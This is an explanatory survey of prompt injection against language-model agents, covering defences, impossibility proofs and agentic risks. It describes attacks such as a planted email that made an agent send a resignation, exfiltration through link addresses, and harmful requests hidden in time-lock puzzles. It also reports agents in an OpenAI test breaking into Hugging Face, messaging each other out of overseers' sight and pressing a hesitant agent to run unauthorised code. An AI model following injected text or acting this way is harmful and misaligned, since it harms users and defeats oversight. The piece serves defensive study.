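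The NCSC's argument draws on the idea of the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using.

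Hardy's solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that both identify a file and authorise the program holding them to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The recruiter's assistant is in the compiler's position, because it has the employer's authority to approve candidates and reads text that candidates write. But Tymshare could change the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each request to open a file. When a model outputs "approve", that output depends on the whole input, and nothing in it records whether the recruiter or the candidate prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way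 SQL injection was. He advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is based on how current models work and does not prove that a full fix is impossible.

Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its post about the Atlas browser that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees, like those of a parameterised query, "challenging". OpenAI relies instead on finding attacks before outsiders do. Its automated attacker writes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it using the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's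 resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, but the post gives no figures for how much this helped. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at a security company and OWASP contributor, still considered the problem unsolved in June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

### Marking, training and filtering

The simplest defence is to show the model which text is data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), from Microsoft, describes several ways to do this, which it calls *spotlighting*. One is to put symbols before and after a document and tell the model never to obey anything between them. A stronger version inserts a special symbol throughout the document. Both depend on the model obeying the warning over the injected instruction. Google tested a variant that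 put a marker after every eight characters of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, rather than by teaching the model to recognise data, and so would probably work poorly in some languages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, delimiters cut the attack success rate from 32.5 to 11.7 percent on one set of attacks, but only from 24.1 to 22.4 percent on another.

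Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares existing models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. It proposes that models follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels.

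Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, show how such training works. In one of their examples, the trusted instruction asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The training procedure pairs a good answer, an omelette recipe, with a bad one about yoga, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad)) ] )

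Here π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, π₀ is that probability before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely. Training shifts these probabilities on the examples it uses, but every answer remains possible, and the shift may not carry over to attacks that look different.

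The model may also learn the wrong rule. An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer because the user's request was the last instruction. Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the beginning, which raised the share of tasks the model completed on an agent test from 15.5 to 84.5 percent.

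Other shortcuts may remain. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave the improved model school mathematics problems, each preceded by one worked example. It got 2.0 percent right, often because it answered the example instead of the question, while the original model got 93.7 percent right. On a multiple-choice test with five worked examples, they found that the improved model scored 16.1 percent, while Chen and colleagues report 67.6 percent, so the set-up clearly matters. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might fix the problem.

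A third defence scans incoming text for injections before the model acts on it. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Learned detectors are more flexible, and one in Zhang and colleagues' comparison missed at most 2.3 percent of injections in any of four test sets. But those attacks came from fixed collections, and the figure does not count false alarms. An injection can also manipulate a detector that is itself a language model. As early as 2022, Willison published an example of an attack that also asked the detector to report that nothing had happened.

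Detectors also struggle with attacks that don't look like attacks. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the email assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two versions of Meta's detector, Prompt Guard, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard for the detectors because they look for the vocabulary of known injections and, like any filter that reads only the email, had no information about what the user had authorised.

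### Building the distinction into the model

Since 2025, researchers have tried to mark the difference between instructions and data inside the model. *ASIDE* does this by changing the embeddings. The software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and turning (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "approve" then has different numbers in the CV than in the system prompt. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, the average attack success rate across several models fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one test and from 45 to 36 percent on another. To check whether the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings for instructions, and the model followed it almost twice as often. They studied only single exchanges, though. When Shilov and colleagues applied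 ASIDE to an agent, the agent could hardly use its tools.

Two designs from autumn 2026 change attention instead. Both multiply the weight a head gives a token by a factor that depends on the token's source:

weight(i, j) ∝ g(source of i, source of j) · exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

In the recruiter's example, an attention head split its weight equally between the request and the hidden line. If the factor g is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 91 percent of the weight and the hidden line gets 9 percent. A factor of zero for untrusted text would block the hidden line completely, but it would also block the rest of the CV.

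Zhang and colleagues use four levels of trust and one table of factors for the whole model, and report attack success rates near zero. Their training examples make the task easier than it would be in practice, because only the injected instruction is labelled untrusted, while the document around it is labelled as permitted content. Recruiting software cannot identify which line of a CV is the attack, so it would have to label the whole CV untrusted. A model that largely ignored untrusted text might then be unable to score the CV.

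Shilov and colleagues let each attention head learn its own factors, so that heads involved in following instructions can ignore the CV while others still read it. This adds only 46,080 numbers to a model with 70 billion parameters. Against a smaller model, the strongest of their trained attackers succeeded 97 percent of the time without the defence and 10 percent with it. An attacker with full access to the model's parameters could still succeed half the time, but needed about three times as much computation. The defence also made the model worse at reporting injections in emails when asked to do so. It flagged 3 percent of them, down from 11 percent. The researchers say the method is not a complete defence, because someone still has to decide which sources to trust.

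### Instructions that belong in the data

Perfectly separating instructions from data would still leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and notes that false data can corrupt the details of an action, such as the values an agent passes to a tool, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, a fraudulent invoice with the wrong account number could cause an agent to misdirect a payment without containing a hidden command.

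Users also want agents to act on what they read. Shilov and colleagues mention installing software, which requires following instructions from an outside source. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is not an instruction, and it may be true. If an agent ignores such statements, it will refuse legitimate refunds, but if it believes them all, it will pay anyone who claims to have approval.

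In their tests, training against injections did not teach a model to make this judgement. They told an email assistant only to summarise messages, then showed it emails claiming that it had permission to reply. The original model replied 54 percent of the time, and the version trained with SecAlign replied 88 percent of the time. The training may have taught it to resist the wording of typical injections, which these emails did not contain. The recruiter's assistant would face the same difficulty with a CV stating that the hiring manager had already approved the candidate. It would need evidence from outside the CV to check this.

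## Has anyone proved that the weakness is permanent?

David C's case that language models are "inherently confusable" rests on how current models work, so a new design could overturn it. A mathematical proof could rule out even designs nobody has tried, but only if they meet its assumptions. Researchers have published three impossibility results since 2025, on filters that rewrite prompts, filters with much less computing power than the model, and agents that have to act on claims they cannot check.

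### Filters that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that receives each prompt before the model does and passes on either the same prompt or a rewritten one. They give every prompt x a danger score f(x), which measures how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. A developer might want the filter, D, to have three properties:

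- Continuity: similar prompts produce similar rewritten prompts, with no sudden jumps.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so the model never receives an unsafe one.

The theorem is that no filter can have all three. It assumes that the danger score is continuous too, that some prompts score below the threshold and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece. (It also needs a mild technical condition that lines, planes and similar spaces satisfy.)

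Because the space is in one piece, some prompt z is not safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The score of z is at least τ because z is not safe, and at most τ because the safe prompts around it all score below τ and the score has no jumps. So z scores exactly τ. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged and has no jumps either, so it must also leave z unchanged. The model then receives a prompt with a score of τ, so the filter is not complete.

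Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof-checking language Lean, so the mathematics is not in doubt. But the basic theorem forces very little. Suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that each prompt's danger score is the number itself, and that the threshold is 0.5. Consider this filter:

D(x) = x if x ≤ 0.5, and 1 − x if x > 0.5

The filter turns 0.9 into 0.1 and 0.51 into 0.49, and it leaves every safe prompt unchanged. It has no jump, because both formulas give 0.5 at x = 0.5. It fails only at that point, which passes through unchanged. A prompt picked at random has no chance of landing exactly there. An attacker who knew the filter could aim for it, but would only get a response at the threshold, which the developer sets. Bhatt and colleagues write that the impossibility is "mathematically true but practically harmless" if the model's behaviour at that level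 is a polite refusal.

A developer could also give up a little utility. A filter that replaces every prompt above 0.49 with the prompt 0.49 is continuous and complete. Among safe prompts, it alters only those between 0.49 and 0.5, and it changes their scores by less than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues prove more generally that if a filter may change the scores of safe prompts by up to ε, some prompt will still have a score of at least τ − ε after filtering, so the safety margin is at most ε.

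### When a whole region stays unsafe

A stronger theorem in the same paper shows that some filters leave a whole region of prompts above the threshold. It depends on how steeply danger rises near z, the prompt that the filter cannot change. Let K be the largest factor by which the filter stretches the distance between two prompts. A prompt at distance d from z then ends up at most Kd from z, so the filter has moved it by at most (K + 1)d. Let ℓ be the most that the danger score changes per unit of distance the filter moves a prompt. The filter can then lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If the score rises from z at a rate G in some direction, and

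G > ℓ(K + 1)

then prompts near z in that direction stay unsafe after filtering.

For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that G is about 5 and ℓ about 1 for a hypothetical filter with K = 1. A prompt at a distance of 0.1 from z would score 0.5 above the threshold. The filter could move it by at most 0.2 and lower its score by at most 0.2, leaving it at least 0.3 above the threshold. In the example with numbers from 0 to 1, G, ℓ and K are all 1. The condition fails because 1 is less than 2, so no region has to stay unsafe.

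The value of ℓ depends on both the filter and the model. If a filter moves prompts in the direction in which danger falls fastest, ℓ is high and the condition is hard to meet. The theorem therefore mainly constrains filters that reduce danger only slightly for the distance they move a prompt.

The paper's experiment illustrates this. The researchers scored responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a grid with two axes: how indirectly a prompt asks for harmful content and how strongly it invokes authority. Of the 82 cells with scores, 66 were unsafe. The researchers then built a smooth filter that met the steepness condition by moving prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which danger fell. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, but so did 65 others. A discontinuous filter, which could make prompts jump up to eight cells,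 left no cell unsafe. Both filters only moved points around a map of measured scores. Writing software that rewrites real prompts so precisely would be much harder.

### Gaps between real prompts

Real prompts are sequences of tokens, and nothing lies halfway between one token and another. Suppose the only prompts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The filter from the earlier example turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.2, so the model never receives an unsafe prompt. There is no prompt at 0.5 to cause a failure. A set of separate points is not connected, so the basic theorem does not apply to it.

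Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can always draw a continuous curve through the measured danger scores of any finite set of prompts, and that the theorem holds for every such curve. This is correct, but the point where the filter must fail may lie in a gap between real prompts.

They also prove a separate theorem for finite sets. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. In the example, 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.4. This happens because the filter has to turn an unsafe prompt into some safe prompt, and it also leaves that safe prompt unchanged. So a filter that never merged two prompts would leave every unsafe prompt unsafe.

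Merging does destroy information, so nobody can tell from the filtered prompt whether the original was an attack, and any logging or detection has to happen before the filter. But this is hardly a security failure, since Bhatt and colleagues themselves describe merging as the way a complete filter works.

They also say that their theorems do not cover training the model to resist attacks, changing its architecture, checking its outputs, combining several defences or having a person review its actions. Nor do the theorems cover blocklists and classifiers that make abrupt yes-or-no decisions, as many injection detectors do. The basic theorem still applies to a defence that chooses the rewritten prompt at random, if the average danger score still varies smoothly. It also applies to a defence that uses a new filter at every turn of a conversation.

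### Instructions locked in a puzzle

A filter that makes abrupt decisions still has to recognise an attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, a filter much weaker than the model cannot recognise attacks. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve.

The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n together with another number, r. To find the solution, a solver squares r, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, squares that remainder, and so on, t times in all:

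solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that someone who does not know p and q has no substantially faster way, even with many computers working in parallel. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut. Suppose p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. Anyone can factor 77, but a real puzzle uses a number too long to factor, and the maker can set t as high as they like.

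In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some further work, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits, which the attacker hides in ordinary text. To write that text, the attacker uses a language model that imitates ordinary users. The model normally picks each word partly at random, and the attacker uses the digits in place of that randomness. The result looks like an innocent question. The target model recovers the digits from the text, spends t steps solving the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter limited to far fewer steps cannot distinguish the question from an innocent one.

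The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that commercial chatbots are like this. The target model in the proof has a special routine for finding and solving puzzles, and the 2025 paper concedes that its behaviour may be contrived. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that this does not matter for a filter imposed from outside by someone who cannot inspect the model. Such a filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This argument rules out a guarantee that covers every model. But a company usually needs a filter only for the model it runs, and the theorem leaves open whether a good one exists.

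The difference in computing power also has to be large. Ball and colleagues point out that real filters are much smaller than the models they protect. The largest version of Meta's Llama Guard, for example, has about 12 billion parameters. But their theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters limited to well under a million steps. It would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power. The 2026 paper's conclusion that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability therefore goes further than the theorem.

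If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to every efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model. Someone must have built the key into the model, so this attack is closer to an undetectable backdoor than to an attack by a stranger. Goldwasser co-wrote both this paper and the one on undetectable backdoors.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, and again it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The proof defines harm so that recognising it means solving a puzzle that is too hard for the filter. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. Where harm is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Ordinary code can check whether an agent is about to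 pay an account that is not on an approved list, however cleverly someone tricked the agent.

The theorems do not cover a filter that can examine the model's parameters, or training that changes the model. Thoroughly rewriting prompts might also work, because it could scramble the hidden digits. Ball and colleagues extend their result to filters that rewrite prompts, but only for kinds of edits that a hidden signal can survive. Nobody yet knows how to hide a signal that survives every kind of edit.

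### When a false claim looks like a true one

Even a filter with unlimited computing power cannot check a fact that it has no evidence about. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian develop this point using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the situation as well as the information itself. The norms specify the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, its type, and the conditions under which it may be shared, such as consent. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to her doctor but not to her employer, unless she agrees.

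Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. When someone emails an assistant asking it to send a contract to an outside firm, the assistant has to work out who is really asking, who will receive the contract, whose interests are at stake, what it would disclose and who authorised it. An attacker can make a forbidden disclosure look legitimate by giving a false answer to one of these questions, such as by inventing an earlier message in which the user agreed. If that message were real, sending the contract would be right. As with the emailed refund request, a rule of ignoring all such messages would block genuine ones too.

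They tested such attacks on an email assistant that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones. In 150 scenarios, the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. A second model wrote emails designed to make it send a message anyway, and revised them after each failure. The attacks succeeded in 96.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for unrefined emails. The best emails also worked on other companies' models without further changes, in 63.3 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. But the assistant had instructions to act without asking the user and no way to check whether an earlier message was real, so the test shows how badly an agent can do without those safeguards.

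The paper contains both an informal argument and a theorem. The theorem concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has faked the evidence. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, p, in both:

chance of obeying the attacker + chance of refusing the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1

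Suppose an assistant cannot check whether a manager has approved a refund, and it grants 30 percent of the requests that claim this approval. It then pays 30 percent of the fraudulent requests and refuses 70 percent of the honest ones. Whatever percentage the developer chooses, at least one of the two error rates is 50 percent or more.

The proof is conditional, because it assumes that such a pair of situations exists and does not show that one exists in any particular deployment. For that, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer only what they call an informal argument, that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts while each method of verification covers only some of them. If a cryptographic signature, a question to the user or the finance department's records can show which situation is real, the theorem does not apply to that pair. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often attacks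 occur. If one such request in 1,000 is fraudulent, an assistant that approves them all is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, although attackers who notice this will send more fraudulent requests.

Many mistakes in the same study were unrelated to this limit. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to send an unapproved message to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34 percent. When the user said that external messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12 percent and zero.

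Stricter defences also seem to make models less useful in practice. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that across a range of models, stronger defences against indirect injection made the model worse at processing harmless text that looks like instructions. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to edit a manual or summarise a list of orders.

### Rice's theorem and verified programs

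A much older impossibility result, Rice's theorem from the 1950s, applies to classical software. It states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "approved". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "approved". The new program prints the word only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

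*LLM Censorship* (2023) applied Rice's theorem to language models that write code, to show that no censor can decide, for every program a model might produce, whether that program's behaviour is permissible. The paper adds that the theorem concerns idealised machines and so does not strictly apply to real computers.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states the limit more generally. If a model can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some procedure can decide which outputs are forbidden. Such a procedure exists for a ban on certain phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would do harm when run. Any filter for harmful programs will therefore be wrong about infinitely many outputs.

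The infinitely many errors could all occur in texts longer than anyone will ever read, because a perfect filter exists in principle for outputs up to any fixed length, as an enormous table with an answer for every possible text. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. They also point out that predicting a program's behaviour is often unnecessary. No checker can always tell in advance whether a program will try to send an email, but software that controls the program's access to the network can stop it when it tries.

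Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for every program, but people have still verified particular programs. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core software that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware), announced a computer-checked proof that its code met its specification. They needed a proof for only this one program, which they had designed with verification in mind.

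Something similar is possible for systems that contain a language model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute the security of 25 small example agents. In each agent, a trusted planner decides which tools to use before the system reads any outside text, and ordinary code checks every tool call. The paper compares each agent with an ideal version whose model never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if an injection lets an attacker learn only what they could also have learned from the ideal version.

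One of the theorems shows that an agent is secure in Dongol's sense if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads outside text. This holds whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the secret data does not affect when the model disobeys. The agent also loses abilities. For example, if the monitor withdraws the tool for sending mail, the agent cannot answer the message it has just read.

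Dongol's proof covers the system around the model and treats the model as untrustworthy. It excludes agents whose model chooses every step, which cause the most concern. Verifying a language model itself the way the seL4 team verified their kernel would require a precise specification of what the model should do with every possible text, and nobody has one.

### Which sense of "inherent" the proofs support

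In the broadest sense, an inherent weakness is one that affects every system that learns from data. None of these results establishes such a weakness, because none derives it from learning. The theorems of Bhatt and colleagues would also apply to a hand-written program with a continuous danger score. They show that one type of filter is inherently incomplete, but they do not settle whether a better-trained or differently built model would need such a filter.

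Ball and colleagues come closest to supporting the weakest sense, in which developers could build safer systems but find them too expensive. If filters that use little computing power fail where filters that use more might succeed, the obstacles are cost and companies' reluctance to let outsiders examine their models. The only permanent limit they establish is that, if their cryptographic assumption holds, no filter that uses little computing power and lacks access to a model's internals can work for every model.

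The trade-off Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove is permanent wherever its condition holds, but it is not specific to AI. A clerk or a classical program that received the same unverifiable email would face the same choice. How often the condition holds depends on what the designers let the agent check and how often they let it interrupt the user. Rice's theorem also applies to classical software, so it cannot show that AI systems are less secure.

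The remaining claim is that the weakness is inherent in present architectures, which is what David C and OpenAI appear to mean. None of these theorems relies on the fact that current models read instructions and data as one sequence, so a model that kept the two fully separate would not contradict any of them. The evidence for the claim is still the way current models read their input and the record of defences that have reduced attacks without stopping them.

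## How does acting autonomously increase the danger?

A chatbot that mistakes a line in a document for an instruction usually just prints a bad answer. An agent that makes the same mistake can send a message or delete a file, and the outcome becomes part of the input for its next step. Raghavan and Schneier, in their essay on Schneier on Security, analyse this cycle as an "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), an idea that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed to describe how fighter pilots make decisions.

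### Four stages an attacker can corrupt

Suppose the user asks the toy mail assistant from the attack-surface example to find out when a parcel will arrive and to tell a colleague.

The assistant first observes by reading the courier's email and tracking page. An attacker can plant a prompt injection or a false delivery date in either. Raghavan and Schneier point out that nothing at this stage authenticates what the assistant reads.

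It then orients itself, interpreting what it has read using its parameters and notes. An attacker may have influenced the parameters months earlier by poisoning the training data, or may have planted a false note in a previous session, such as a claim that the courier now uses a different website.

Next, the model decides what to do. An attacker who can tamper with its fine-tuning can change which actions it prefers. Raghavan and Schneier also place misaligned objectives and reward hacking at this stage, and both can arise without an attacker. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

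Finally, the assistant acts when the scaffolding carries out the tool call the model wrote. An attacker who controls a tool can make it behave differently from its description. The model can check that a call to "submit SQL query" has the right form, but it can't check whether the tool also sends a copy of the database to the attacker.

These stages classify attacks and do not correspond to separate parts of the software. A language model orients and decides in the same calculation, so one hidden line in an email can corrupt both. The loop matters more than the stages because it can carry an error forward. If the assistant writes a false date in its notes, every later step may start from that date, whereas a person using a chatbot reads each answer before anything else happens and has a chance to notice the error.

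### What each addition changes

Developers turn a chatbot into an autonomous agent by adding several things, which affect security in different ways.

| Addition | New entry points | Damage | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tool results and tool descriptions | Each tool adds powers | Little direct effect |
| Stored memory | Notes and saved conversations | One attack can work repeatedly | Harm may come long after the attack |
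| Other agents | Messages between agents | Agents can pool access and effort | The original cause is harder to trace |
| Speed | None | More actions before anyone intervenes | Less time to check each action |
| Fewer approvals | None | More bad actions go ahead | People may find out only afterwards |

Tools can also do more damage together than separately. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Software that checks each call on its own would miss such an attack.

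When an assistant has memory, an attack can cause harm long after it takes place. Suppose a stranger's email gets the assistant to note that invoices from a certain firm need no approval. The user deletes the email the next day, but the note remains, and two months later the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice from that firm. Raghavan and Schneier argue that such an injection is hard to remove, because a summary of the assistant's history may preserve it, while erasing the history also destroys whatever was useful in it. They reason from how stored memory works and do not measure how often such attacks succeed.

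When agents work together, each one's output becomes another's input. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on an outside company's system. Another then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. The agents wrote these messages themselves, but an attacker who gained control of one agent could use the same channel to influence the rest.

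The faster an agent acts, the more it can do before anyone stops it. If a supervisor checks once an hour, a clerk who sends a message every five minutes can send 12 bad ones between checks, while an agent that sends one every two seconds can send 1,800. Raghavan and Schneier treat this loss of time for checking as part of a trilemma between being fast, smart and secure.

In the July incident, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring exposed the agents on July 19, but they had re-established their means of communication 11 days earlier. An OpenAI team had already noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance.

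Requiring human approval before an AI system acts gives someone a chance to stop an action prompted by a hostile message, though it doesn't keep the message out. Developers have been requiring fewer approvals because they slow the work down. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* records that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which asks for fewer approvals, the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

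### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three, because the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. In Willison's example, a stranger's message says that the user wants password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. If the assistant obeys, the stranger can take over the user's other accounts.

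The user could remove the private data by giving the assistant a separate mailbox for public enquiries. The model might still obey the stranger's message, but the mailbox would contain no password-reset emails to forward. The stranger could at most make the assistant send embarrassing replies in the user's name.

Removing the untrusted content would mean that the assistant could read only what the user has written. This would keep the malicious instruction from reaching the model, but it would also block most of the mail that the user wants help with. If the assistant could also read messages from colleagues, it would be exposed to anything they forward from outside.

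The third option is to let the assistant read the whole mailbox but close every channel through which it could send data out. Taking away the tool for sending mail is not enough, because the assistant also opens web pages, and a request for a page can carry stolen text in the address. Willison adds that images and links can carry data out in the same way. Other channels are easy to overlook. In Anthropic's example, an agent sent a message through a calendar invitation. With every such channel closed, the assistant could still search, summarise and write drafts, which the user would send by hand. According to Willison, when researchers reported attacks of this kind on commercial products, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the channel that let data out.

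The trifecta covers only data theft. Even if the assistant cannot send data out, a hostile message could make it delete the mailbox, which requires only untrusted content and the power to delete. Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. Each tool may be reasonable by itself, but no supplier controls the combination.

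### The same model in a chat and in an agent

Researchers can measure how much the agent set-up matters by giving the same model the same task in a chat and in an agent. Most such experiments have studied harmful requests from users, which makes the user the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. The experiments therefore test whether a model's trained refusals still hold when it can take actions instead of only writing text.

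Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, prepared chat and browser versions of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, complied with 12 percent of them in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent. The researchers then tried four kinds of attack, including rewrites by people, on the requests that the agent had refused, and at least one worked for each request. The resulting 100 percent is not directly comparable with the 12 percent in chat, which was measured without these attacks. The gap between chat and agent behaviour also varied between models. As agents, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 percent of the requests when asked directly, and Kumar and colleagues report that these two models changed least from chat.

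The model and the intended harm stayed the same, but the request and its context changed. A chat request for a deceptive email became a request to write one to a named person, and the agent also received a description of the web page and a history of its own actions. Kumar and colleagues tested whether long inputs were to blame by putting about 25,000 tokens from a web page before the chat requests, but this made a clear difference only for Gemini 1.5. Giving the models dummy tools also did little to weaken their refusals. The researchers suspect that refusal training included too few examples of agents at work.

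*A Survey on Agentic Security* reports a similar result from Chiang and colleagues (2025). Their web agent failed to refuse 46.6 percent of malicious tasks, though the underlying model refused all of them on its own.

Coding agents show a smaller average effect. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models would write malicious programs, first when asked directly and then through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The models were GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3-8B. The average attack success rate rose from 31 to 45 percent, and the mean of the seven models' individual ratios was 1.6. Llama 3-8B went from 35 to 72.5 percent, while GPT-4.1 fell from 34 to 15 percent. GPT-4.1 often asked for clarification, but got no reply because the test was fully automated.

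Part of the rise came from the scaffolding. When a model refused, OpenHands sent a scripted message telling it to continue, and the model would often recast the task as an educational demonstration and write the program. A developer could edit that script without changing the model. Saha and colleagues also added an instruction to check each task for possible harm before starting. On a harder set of tasks, the instruction reduced compliance by 19 to 43 percentage points in four of the five models tested, but barely reduced it in Qwen3-235B.

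*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the comparison more tightly by keeping the wording of the requests the same. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 58 percent of harmful requests in chat and 3 percent as an agent. The researchers traced much of the change to the format of the tool descriptions, which agents usually receive in JSON, a structured format full of brackets and field names. They measured how well the model's internal numbers separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with JSON tool descriptions, but 0.89 when the same descriptions were in plain text. Replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the format helped much less.

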